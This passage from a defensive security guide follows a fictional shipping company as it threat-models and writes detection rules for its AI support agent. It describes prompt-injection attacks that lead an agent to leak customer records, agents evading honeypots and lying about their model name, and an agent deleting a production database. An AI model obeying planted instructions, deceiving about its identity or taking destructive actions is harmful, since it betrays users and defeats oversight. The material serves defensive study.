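| 2. The same text sits in a customer's delivery notes until the agent reads them | The same two | Demonstrations with stored instructions |
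| 3. A poisoned package steals the agent's credentials, and the attacker logs in directly | Supply Chain Compromise; Valid Accounts | Real attacks, including the one on LiteLLM |
| 4. The agent sends one customer's records to another by mistake | None, because there is no attacker | A coding agent at Replit deleted a production database in 2025 |

The fourth path belongs in the model because an agent with broad permissions can do damage without an attacker. In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out one condition and cancels the paid ones too.

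The evidence column guards against treating every published threat as equally real. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers and frameworks may list threats that nobody has systematically tried on a working agent.

### The CISA and OWASP guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance released on 1 May, sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents, tools and outside services connect) and accountability.

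In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool from another supplier. The agent still relies on permissions that it checked at start-up, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. All four of Calder's paths stop at the support agent, so the team would need a fifth if it connected that agent to others.

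The agencies recommend building threat models from up-to-date lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's, and updating the models as attackers change their behaviour. They also recommend rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't explain how to calculate likelihood. Reversibility is a useful addition to the usual two because Calder may be able to correct a wrong delivery address but cannot recall a stolen record. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out an agent that can read every customer's record. If Calder runs one anyway, a senior manager should explicitly accept that risk.

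*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is the other main checklist. The table applies it to Calder, with definitions adapted from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

| OWASP entry | Meaning | Calder's support agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | Exposed through every email |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Exposed: lookup and outgoing mail |
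| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent has more authority than the task needs | Exposed: its login covers all customers |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or package is malicious | Exposed: path 3 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Not exposed unless it gains a shell |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Stored text misleads the agent later | Exposed: path 2 |
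| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Not exposed while it works alone |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Not exposed while it works alone |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A persuasive agent gets a person to approve something harmful | Exposed if staff start approving its messages |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Possible with or without an attacker |

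The entries overlap, and Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten. One hostile email to Calder could involve ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03. If the team estimated a likelihood for each entry and added them up, it would count that email three times. The team should instead estimate the likelihood of each attack path and use the entries as labels and reminders.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries and describe the risks as "not theoretical". But the incidents differ in kind. The security company Positive Security demonstrated the attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent, whereas the Replit incident involved no attacker. Neither kind of incident is evidence of how often criminals attack support agents.

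A longer guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes 17 threats and organises the work around four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, what to do about those failures and how good the analysis is. Calder's inventory covers the first question and its attack paths cover the second. OWASP lets each organisation choose its own method, but points to MAESTRO, a method for examining an agent system layer by layer.

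### Tests of threat-modelling methods

With STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, developers check each part of a system for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Researchers have adapted STRIDE and other methods for AI, but have seldom tested the new versions on real systems.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three AI-specific threat-modeling methods to a small company's working system, which uses language models to process customers' emails and also writes market reports. The methods found different threats, and all offered limited help with software supply chains and human-centred security problems. This suggests that Calder should try more than one method and ask separately about suppliers and staff. The researchers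 measured coverage against an OWASP list, so the study can't show whether the methods would find a threat that OWASP had missed. The seven developers who rated the methods had read a report on the results but had not used the methods themselves.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses a similar measure for a protocol that lets agents make payments. It compares the output of a STRIDE-based tool with a catalogue derived from MAESTRO, and a language model judges which threats match. Agreement between the two lists doesn't show that either describes what attackers will do. Other proposals are further from practice. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) derives its threats from published research and theoretical analysis. *ATAG* (2025) generates attack diagrams for multi-agent systems and demonstrates them on case studies.

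*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, comes closer to measuring risk. It paired each of 22 threat scenarios with 21 attacks and ran each pair five times against a working research assistant, or 2,310 runs in total. It also measured each attack's effect at three points in the workflow, which shows where an attack is stopped. Calder needs the same kind of breakdown to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

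### Frequency and loss

A common method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) separates how often losses occur from how large they are. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that frequency is hard to estimate for AI, partly because vulnerability databases don't track how often models fail.

Calder divides path 1 into stages. It expects 200 hostile messages a year. Each has a 20% chance of passing the mail filters, the agent obeys 2% of those it reads, and 50% of the resulting actions go through. The other half fail because, for instance, the agent looks up the wrong record or reaches a sending limit. The expected number of successful thefts per year is

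200 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.4

In other words, about 40 messages reach the agent, it obeys 0.8 of them, and Calder should expect two thefts every five years. If thefts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a given year is

1 − e^(−0.4) = 33%

Calder estimates that one theft would cost $150,000 in investigation, customer notification and lost business, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. Past cyber incidents are a reasonable guide to how much an incident will cost, but not to how often one will happen. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure agents, uses insurance claims and public loss records to estimate severity, but does not treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

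### An intelligence update

In the autumn, several other shipping companies tell Calder that hostile mail to their support agents has tripled. Calder's own filter is also catching three times as many messages, so the team raises the first number from 200 to 600.

A report should change only the numbers it is relevant to. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers: they can launch more attacks, succeed more often, or go after larger and better-defended victims. The news from the shipping companies is an example of the first. A report that attackers now exploit new patches within hours should change the estimate for Calder's servers, not this one. The same is true of the NCSC's warning about attackers who run their own agents.

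The team then restricts the agent to sending mail to addresses already in Calder's customer records, which cuts the chance that an action goes through from 50% to 5%. Some risk remains because the attacker may have a customer account or control a customer's mailbox.

| Situation | Expected thefts a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.4 | 33% | $60,000 |
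| Attempts triple | 1.2 | 70% | $180,000 |
| Attempts triple, known addresses only | 0.12 | 11% | $18,000 |

Halving the share of messages that pass the filters would have reduced the chance only from 70% to 45%. The address rule also works after a message has passed the filters and the agent has obeyed it.

Attackers could also adapt to the address rule. Opening a customer account may take only a few minutes, and if attackers routinely opened one, the last factor would rise back towards 50% and the chance of a theft would rise towards 70%. Calder could prevent this by limiting each lookup to the customer whose message the agent is answering, so that an agent under an attacker's control would have no other customer's records to send.

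### Weak points in the calculation

The formula treats the 200 messages as 200 separate chances, but attackers often send the same text many times. Suppose they send ten different texts 20 times each, and each text either works every time or never. The expected number of thefts is still 0.4, but the chance of at least one falls from 33% to 2%, and a year with any thefts would have at least 20. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, because a model can respond differently to the same text. For the same reason, NVIDIA's 2,310 runs are not 2,310 independent tests, since they repeat 462 combinations of scenario and attack.

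Calder can't count the hostile messages directly either, because it mainly sees the ones its filters catch. If it caught 160 and assumes that 20% get through, it estimates a total of 200, with 40 reaching the agent. If 40% actually get through, the total is about 267, with 107 reaching the agent, and the chance of a theft rises from 33% to 66%. To check the assumption, the team would have to search a sample of the mail that the filters let through.

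Laboratory success rates don't transfer directly. Calder's 2% is close to the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for mostly crude injections, and a determined attacker would do much better. Suppose such an attacker sends Calder ten carefully written messages. Half pass the filters, the agent obeys half of those it reads, and without the address rule, half of the resulting actions go through. The expected number of thefts is 1.25, slightly more than from all 600 ordinary messages, so the team should estimate targeted attacks on a separate line.

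Copying another organisation's score is worse than copying a success rate, because the assumptions behind a score are also hidden. The 9 in the OpenClaw case depends on that developer's tools and chat app. It also leaves out the number of attempts, so it would have stayed at 9 when attacks on Calder tripled. Anthropic's ARiES score ranks accounts that misuse Claude, not companies that might be attacked.

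At 0.4 thefts a year, Calder has a 67% chance of a year with no thefts, so one such year would not show that the model is too pessimistic. Calder can learn more from the earlier stages, for example by checking whether about 40 hostile messages reached the agent and whether the agent ever made a lookup that no customer's request explained.

### Ranges and decisions

Each factor is uncertain, so the team should estimate it as a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses estimates from experts and combines them using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the result.

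Calder estimates that after attempts triple, there will be 300 to 1,200 messages, 10 to 40% of which will pass the filters. The agent will obey 0.5 to 8% of those that pass. An action has a 30 to 80% chance of going through without the address rule and a 2 to 12.5% chance with it. The team believes each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and treats the ranges as independent. It assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so half the middle value is as likely as double.

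Without the address rule, 90% of the simulated results fall between about 0.2 and 7 thefts a year. The rule costs Calder $8,000 a year in extra staff work. At 0.2 thefts a year, preventing 90% of them saves $27,000, so the rule pays for itself even near the bottom of the range, and Calder can adopt it without a better estimate.

The next, harder decision is whether to have a person approve every outgoing message, which would cost $60,000 a year. With the rule in place, the range is 0.02 to 0.8 thefts a year, or a 2 to 56% chance of at least one. Even if the reviewers caught every theft, approval would pay for itself only above 0.4 thefts a year. The middle estimate is 0.12, but the average is about 0.24 because the range extends much further above the middle than below it. Approval is therefore not worth the cost on average, although there is about a 15% chance that the true rate is above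 0.4. A company that could not survive a large theft might reasonably pay for approval anyway.

The share of hostile messages that the agent obeys has the widest range, so Calder should measure it before deciding. The team could send 300 test messages to a safe copy of the agent, all of them different, because repeating one message would tell the team very little. If the agent obeys 2% of hostile messages, the team should expect about six failures, and if it obeys 5%, about 15. With the other ranges unchanged, human approval becomes worthwhile at about 5%.

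### Revision triggers

A risk model goes out of date when the agent changes, even if attackers do nothing new. Sotiropoulos warns against treating assurance as "one and done". In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent approves fraudulent payments. The company had checked the agent's permissions only when first deploying it, and other agents later came to rely on it.

Reviewing the model after every software release may be impractical. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agent projects tracked by OWASP release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. Calder can instead decide in advance which events require a revision and which part of the model each one affects.

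| Event | What to revise |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool, a credential or a wider permission | The inventory, and any path that could now end in a new harm |
| The agent starts reading a new source, or new people can write to an old one | The inventory, and the start of each path |
| Calder changes the model or makes a major change to the scaffold | The share of messages the agent obeys, after a new test |
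| Hostile messages exceed 1,000 a year | The number of attempts, and the decision on human approval |
| A credible report describes attackers opening accounts to get past address rules | The chance that an action goes through |
| The team finds an agent that is not in the registry | The inventory, and the way the team searches for agents |
| A theft occurs, or the agent makes a lookup that no request explains | Every factor on that path, or a new path if none fits |
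| Six months pass without any of these | The whole model |

The threshold is 1,000 messages because, if the other ranges stay the same, that is roughly the volume at which the average reaches 0.4 thefts a year and human approval starts to pay for itself. A threshold based on a decision is more useful than a general instruction to watch for increases, because the team knows what to reconsider when the count reaches it.

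Some reports change how effective a control should be considered, even if attacks are no more frequent. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers tamper with the agent's working environment so that commands on its approved list did something harmful. Cursor ran those commands without asking for permission, so the list made the attack easier. A company that had counted such a list as a strong defence would have to raise its risk estimate, even if nobody had yet attacked it.

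Each number in Calder's model should therefore have a date, a source and an owner. When a report arrives, the owner can check whether it affects that number and, if so, record the old value beside the new one.

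## Writing detection rules for agent activity

Calder Freight's risk model includes an attack in which hidden text in an email makes the support agent look up other customers' records and send them out. To catch this attack in progress, the team has to write each step as a condition that a program can check against the logs. All of Calder's figures and thresholds below are invented.

### Five kinds of log

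| Log | Question | What Calder loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | What did the agent do, with which inputs and results? | The order of events, and the difference between a step the task needed and one it didn't |
| Content sources | Who could have written each piece of text that the agent read? | The link between a harmful action and the email, page or memory that caused it |
| Identity use | Which account or key performed each action, and from which machine? | Signs that someone has stolen the agent's password and is using it elsewhere |
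| Outbound traffic | Which addresses received data, and how much? | Evidence of data leaving by a route other than the agent's own tools |
| Host and cloud events | Which programs ran, and which accounts, keys and settings changed? | Most of what an intruder's own agent does after breaking in |

The log should record who wrote each piece of content as well as which system supplied it, because customers write some of the text in Calder's own database. If the agent saves such text to its memory, the label identifying the author has to stay with it.

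All five logs also need to record the same session number. Otherwise an analyst has to match events by time, which is unreliable when the agent is serving several customers at once. Because the logs will contain customers' data, Calder has to protect the logs as carefully as the database.

### Common formats and published rules

Agents from different suppliers record the same event in different ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software logs, is developing a common format based on spans, which are timed records of single operations. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that recent versions added details of tool calls and conventions for MCP, but that the format was still in "Development" status in May.

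Field names can still change. One version replaced `gen_ai.system`, which identified the model's supplier, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing software not to switch versions by default, so Calder could easily have one agent using each name. A rule that tests only the new field would never fire for the agent still using the old one, and would fail without producing an error message.

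OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the list of tool definitions opt-in. If Calder doesn't switch it on, the team may be unable to tell whether someone poisoned a tool's description. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the format has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, which help a developer trace a fault, but none for who authorised the agent to act or under what limits. Calder would have to add fields for the customer whose request the agent is handling and any employee who approved an action.

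Coding agents can use the format too. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says Claude Code can emit the conversation ID, the model and the name of each tool.

Calder can take some of its rules from published sources. Abstract Security's *Agentic Attacks* offers fingerprints, behaviours and detection logic for frameworks such as ARTEX, and security teams share many other rules in an open format called Sigma. Published rules work best for behaviour that varies little between victims. No vendor knows which records Calder's support agent should read, so Calder has to write the rules that depend on this itself.

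### Suspicious content

The simplest rule checks the text that the agent reads.

```
IF   someone outside Calder wrote the content
AND  injection_score(content) > 0.9
THEN save a copy and alert
```

A rule can score the text an agent reads for signs of prompt injection, using a list of known phrases or a model trained to recognise instructions aimed at AI systems. Such a rule can fire before the agent has done any harm, but most of its alerts will be useless. An honest customer may write "please ignore my previous message", and many web pages carry notes to bots as jokes or to deter scrapers. An attacker may also evade the rule by changing the wording, switching languages or putting the text in an image.

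Calder can still use such a weak rule if it doesn't send every match to an analyst. The rule could mark the session as suspicious, and other rules could use lower thresholds for marked sessions.

### Forbidden sequences

A sequence rule ignores wording and looks for a dangerous combination of steps.

```
IN one session, IN this order:
  1. the agent reads content that an outsider wrote
  2. the agent reads a credential, or the record of
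     anyone other than the sender
  3. the agent sends data outside Calder
THEN alert
```

In nearly every normal session, the support agent reads an outsider's email, looks up that person's record and sends a reply. A rule that treated every customer record as secret would fire on nearly all of these sessions. Exempting the sender's own record leaves false alarms from cases like an office manager asking about a colleague's parcel or a customer writing from a new address.

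An attacker can avoid the rule by spreading the steps over several sessions, for instance by planting a false fact in the agent's memory for later use. If the saved text keeps the label marking it as an outsider's, reading the memory counts as step 1 and the rule still works. The rule can also miss data that leaves by a route Calder hasn't counted as sending, such as an image address that a chat program fetches automatically.

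### Unusual tempo or parallelism

Rules about speed are meant for an attacker's own agent working inside Calder's network.

```
FOR each account not on the list of approved automation:
IF   it ran more than 50 commands in 5 minutes
     with a median gap under 3 seconds
OR   it was active on more than 3 machines in 1 minute
THEN alert
```

The three-second threshold lies between the median gaps that Dekel and Fakterman measured for agents (1.4 seconds) and for people (23.9 seconds). It doesn't separate agents from ordinary scripts, so without the list of approved automation, every backup and software release would trigger the rule. The list also creates a weakness, because an intruder who steals an approved account can work at full speed without triggering it.

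An attacker can also evade the rule by slowing the agent to the human pace. Running 800 commands would then take more than five hours, instead of about 19 minutes at one command every 1.4 seconds, so the rule would still give defenders more time. Attackers could evade it more effectively by dividing the work among many slow accounts. Calder could respond by also counting commands per machine.

### Unusual identity use

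Each of the agent's credentials has a narrow purpose, which makes misuse easier to define than it is for a person's account.

```
IF   someone uses the support agent's database login
AND  (the request comes from any machine except
      the agent's server
      OR the tool-call log shows no matching lookup
      within 5 seconds)
THEN alert
```

This rule would catch an attacker who steals the login through a poisoned software package and connects to the database directly. The tool-call log alone would not reveal this attack, because the agent does nothing during it.

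The rule will trigger when database staff borrow the login for maintenance or when a log entry arrives late. Calder can prevent most of these alerts by forbidding staff to share the login. The rule can't catch an intruder who hijacks the agent, because the request then comes from the right machine with a matching lookup.

### Contact with a decoy

A honeypot can be as small as one password. Calder could leave a fake administrator password in a file on the shipment server and add a fictional customer to its database.

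```
IF   anyone tries to log in with the decoy password
OR   the decoy customer's record appears in
     an agent's lookup or an outgoing message
THEN alert at once
```

No legitimate task needs the fictional customer or the fake password, so an alert on either deserves immediate attention. However, a report covering every customer will include the fictional one, and Calder's own search for exposed passwords will find the fake one. To avoid false alarms from that search, the password rule fires when someone uses the password, not when a program reads the file.

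A decoy fails if an attacker never comes across it, or recognises it and leaves it alone. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that fake credentials are harder to recognise than fake servers, because an attacker can't test a password without using it.

### The base-rate problem

Attacks are so rare among normal activity that even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose Calder's agents make 2,000,000 tool calls in a month, of which 20 are malicious. A rule that examines single calls catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

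true alerts = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alerts = 1,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 336 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for two people.

Now suppose the same calls belong to 40,000 sessions, of which five are malicious. A sequence rule catches 80% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others:

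true alerts = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alerts = 39,995 × 0.0005 ≈ 20

One alert in six is real, and an analyst can check all 24 in four hours.

Raising the first rule's catch rate to 100% would add only two true alerts and leave the same 2,000 false ones. For one in six of its alerts to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.0045%. Grouping its alerts by session might not help much either. If the false alarms fell at random, they would be spread over about 1,950 sessions.

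On average, the sequence rule misses one of the five attacks. The single-call rule would probably flag something in all five, because it would have to miss all of the roughly four malicious calls in a session to miss the attack. But analysts with 2,000 alerts to read may never reach the important ones. Calder could send analysts only the sequence alerts and keep the single-call alerts as background for investigations.

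### The detection-in-depth study

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a study by Mittelsteadt and colleagues on detecting attackers' agents. Their approach, which they call detection-in-depth, combines several layers, from checking who is connecting to sharing evidence between organisations. They argue that defenders need these layers because no single rule or observer will catch every agent.

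They expect three problems:

- Agents can vary their code and behaviour so much that defenders have few repeated patterns to learn from. PROMPTFLUX, a type of malware that Google documented in 2025, has a prompt asking the Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour.
- Attackers can divide the work among several models, so that each provider receives only harmless-looking requests. In one experiment, researchers who split requests for malicious code between two models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately.
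- Attackers can run sophisticated operations against many targets at once, producing more serious alerts than analysts can investigate.

The first of these has so far been less of a problem than the study suggested it might be. Six months later, the agents that Dekel and Fakterman tracked still used standard tools and left recognisable notes in their scripts, though agents that did neither may have gone undetected.

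One of the study's proposals is an agent identifier, a digital credential that an agent presents whenever it contacts another organisation. It would combine a permanent, cryptographically protected number with a description of the agent's operator, model and permissions. Other organisations could check it against a registry. In the study's fictional example, a hospital's agent has permission to submit insurance claims. When it also starts requesting a patient's old records, the insurer's security team sees that the requests don't match its permissions, blocks the agent and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

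Calder could use identifiers to extend its identity rules to agents it doesn't own, such as those that customers send to book shipments. Identifiers would help much less against an intruder running a private model, who would have no reason to register it. But once most legitimate agents had identifiers, a missing one would be a reason to look more closely. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could steal or rotate identifiers, and that an agent working through an ordinary browser has no straightforward way to present one. There are also several competing, incompatible standards.

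The study's case for automated triage, in which AI systems sort alerts before people read them, starts with research finding that security centres receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never review 67% of them. In a controlled test, analysts with AI assistance investigated more accurately and finished 45 to 61% faster. In another exercise, an experimental system halved the number of alerts that people had to review.

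If a triage system halved the 2,000 false alerts from Calder's single-call rule and kept all 18 true ones, fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts would be real. Switching to the sequence rule helps far more than adding triage. A triage system also has to read text that attackers wrote, which could include instructions to dismiss the alert.

### Results from agent honeypots

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend honeypots designed for agents, which can provide evidence from real attacks. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early one from the non-profit Palisade Research, a decoy server that accepts remote logins. The server displays instructions to run an odd command, which a script will ignore and a person is unlikely to follow. The researchers then use response speed to separate agents from people. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential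 agents, or roughly one in a million.

By December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16.6 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of which had passed both tests. The 14 came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 attempts had passed 21 million, while the number of potential agents was still 14.

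Attackers may still have been using agents. Most visitors to the honeypot are probably scanners looking for easy targets, and the first test becomes weaker as models learn to resist prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found injection unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5. It also warns that a planted instruction immediately reveals the trap to an agent that recognises it.

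Decoys that imitate AI systems attract more relevant visitors. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* reports that attacks on its network of decoy agents and model servers began on the first day, and that some attackers exploited flaws within a day of their publication. Others tried to run hacking agents on the decoy models, in one case against a live website. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, gives no totals. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes visitors to a decoy model server who tried to collect cloud credentials, partly by asking the model for them. The server recorded no lateral movement, but it wasn't designed to allow any.

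Agents often fall for decoys when they haven't been told what to look for. *Honeyval* (2026) tested web honeypots that used a language model to generate their replies. These honeypots fooled the attacking agents most of the time and kept most of them busy longer than a honeypot with fixed rules did. Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that research by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity also found that models often fall for decoys.

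In a test cited by Pasquini and colleagues, an attacking agent correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed specific clues, and 19% without the list. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) proposes an agent that screens machines for signs of a honeypot before connecting, attacks the most promising ones first and leaves if it detects such signs later. Better replies from the decoy won't fully prevent detection. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots and language models, a model can write believable responses but can't hide the machine's open ports or reproduce the timing of a real system.

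Decoys are still useful inside a network, where an intruder needs credentials and has few places to get them. In the largest study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys, even when the researchers had warned them that the network contained some. An agent that avoids everything suspicious will also miss some real targets.

Some researchers have built decoys that attack the attacker. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that six such decoys ran code inside ARTEX's container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs. Running code on a stranger's machine may be illegal, so Calder's decoys should only record activity.

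### Identifying the attacker's model and scaffold

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that show which model and scaffold an attacker is using, without relying on prompt injection. One is an MCP server that appears to hold the keys to a group of electricity substations. A visitor has to name its model in a routine-looking field to open a session. It also has to write several short texts, such as a risk assessment, to get the keys.

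Agents often give a false name, usually that of an older model. One agent running Grok 4.6 sent 123 opening requests under 41 different names, some spelled in several ways. One identification method discards known placeholders and accepts the first plausible name, which was correct in 89% of runs. If there is no plausible name, a classifier compares the visitor's writing with samples from known models. This combined method picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs, while the classifier alone was right only about half the time.

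The researchers identify the scaffold by how it handles routine events. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens certain credentials before the model reads them, so an agent that tries to log in with a shortened credential is probably running on Hermes Agent. In another test, they leave a request unanswered for 150 seconds and record when the visitor gives up. Fixed rules based on such tests correctly identified which of four scaffolds was running in 92% of runs.

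An attacker can defeat the naming test with a short instruction. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%, but this test was easier than the earlier one because the classifier's training data included every model, scaffold and task.

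Knowing which model an attacker used helps Calder work out which provider might hold the attacker's prompts. The use of the same model in two incidents is weak evidence that they are connected. The model doesn't identify the attacker, since many people use the same one.

### Telling agents from people and scripts

Calder may also want to know whether a visitor to its website is a person, a script or an agent. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) collected 1,383 visits from people, conventional tools and six web agents, then trained classifiers to tell them apart.

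| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address and network owner | 60% |
| The way the program sets up an encrypted connection | 45% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser details, such as screen size and permissions | 93% |
| All of the above | 99% |

Stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. For example, the stealth mode of an agent called Crawl4AI reported a browser permission setting that doesn't exist in the standard. Detecting an agent doesn't stop it, though, and two of the agents got past every anti-bot defence the researchers tried.

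The 99% figure comes from favourable test conditions. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, and the classifier was tested on further visits from the same tools it had trained on. Calder's customers use far more kinds of device.

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tested their classifiers on shopping tasks that were not in the training data. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy across 720 visits, but only twelve people took part. They also tried a direct test in which the visitor reads a passage and answers a question that a simple script can't. Eight models averaged 96.5% on these questions. The test can separate an agent from a script, but a person could also pass it.

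Neither study separates hostile agents from helpful ones. Some of Calder's customers may send agents to compare prices or book deliveries, and a rule that treated every agent as an intruder would block them. The label is more useful alongside other evidence, so that Calder responds to an agent that tries 40 passwords but not to one that reads the price list. Many attacking agents send requests without a browser, and for those Calder has only the less accurate evidence in the first three rows.

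### Small gains over many steps

A rule doesn't need a high chance of catching each step if the intruder has to take many of them. UK AISI's simulated network intrusion has 32. If Calder had a 5% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance that an intruder would complete all 32 unseen would be

0.95^32 = 19%

With a 10% chance at each step, it would be

0.90^32 = 3%

Calder's chance of detecting an intruder within the first ten steps would also rise from 40% to 65%, and an intruder caught at step ten has probably stolen less than one caught at step thirty. Mittelsteadt and colleagues make a similar argument based on published modelling. They add that barriers help even when an intruder eventually gets past them, because every new attempt is another chance to detect the intruder.

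The steps of a real intrusion aren't independent. An intruder who uses one stolen account throughout will look unusual either at many steps or at none. If the cloud log is switched off, every rule that depends on it fails at once. An attacker who knows how to avoid one rule can probably avoid others too.

Suppose half of all intruders have a 10% chance of detection at each step, while the other half use an approved automation account that every rule ignores. The average chance of detection is still 5% per step, but 52% of intruders go undetected, compared with 19% if every intruder faced a 5% chance. Doubling the first group's detection rate to 20% lowers the undetected share only to 50%. Leaving that rate at 10% and adding a rule that gives Calder a 5% chance per step of detecting intruders who use the automation account lowers it to 11%.

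More rules also mean more false alarms. If Calder had a separate rule for each of the 32 steps and each rule produced 20 false alerts a month, analysts would have 640 to check. The team should first write rules for accounts and logs that no existing rule covers, and add rules for activity that is already covered only if analysts have time to read the alerts.

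## Testing and updating detections, and responding in time

Calder Freight's sequence rule looks for an agent that reads untrusted text, then reads a secret, and then sends data out. The team expects the rule to catch 80% of such attacks, but this is a guess until someone stages attacks and counts how many the rule detects. All of Calder's figures here and below are invented.

### How to test a rule

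The easiest test is for the team to replay 10,000 recorded sessions, about a week of normal work, through the rule and read every alert. Even if there are no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% range), or 12 a month across Calder's 40,000 sessions. One week may also leave out the month-end reports and software releases that often set off rules.

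Recordings rarely contain attacks, so the team also needs an isolated copy of the agent, with fictional customers, credentials that don't work on real systems and a mailbox that can't reach the outside world. The team sends planted instructions to this copy and checks whether the rule fires. To imitate an intruder on a server, the team can use Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripted attacks, each linked to an ATT&CK technique.

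If the agent ignores the planted text, it won't make the harmful sequence of tool calls that the rule is meant to detect, so the rule goes untested. The team should therefore also run a script that makes the tool calls a hijacked agent would make.

Catching one version of an attack is little evidence that the rule will catch others, so the team varies the wording, the language, the hiding place and the order of the steps. Changing the order exposes a flaw in Calder's rule. If the agent looks up a customer's record for a legitimate reason and then reads the hostile email, the record is already in its prompt, and the agent can send it out without triggering the rule, which requires the email to come first. Calder should change the rule to accept those two steps in either order, then replay the recordings to see how many false alarms the change adds.

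Suppose the rule catches 16 of 20 variants. That matches the expected 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from 58% to 92%, and real attackers may use variants that nobody at Calder thought of. The four misses are more useful than the percentage, because if they all involve the agent's memory, one repair may fix them all.

The team also measures the delay between the harmful step and the alert. The sequence rule fires only when data is leaving, so even an instant alert comes too late to prevent the theft. To stop the theft, Calder could have the email tool hold any message from a session that has already combined a stranger's text with a secret.

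The team should repeat these tests whenever the model, the scaffold or the log format changes. It should also send a harmless staged event through each rule every day, to find any rule that a renamed log field has silently disabled.

### Covered on paper, caught in a test

Security teams often keep a chart of ATT&CK techniques and mark each one as covered once they have a rule for it, but the rule may not catch the attack. Many techniques also have no public rule to start from. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 60 of 193 ATT&CK patterns had a public rule in the Sigma format.

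*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) measured that difference. Maiorano simulated attacks on a web application and an AI application, and a program turned each successful attack into a Sigma rule. Coverage on paper was complete, and all 17 rules converted without errors for two common log-search systems. Maiorano then tested the rules for AI attacks on 50 harmful prompts from a public collection that had not been used to write them.

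| Rules | Tested in | Prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | A test program | 0 of 50 |
| Keywords and text patterns, prototype | A test program | 31 of 50 |
| Keywords and text patterns, final version | The rule generator | 30 of 50 |
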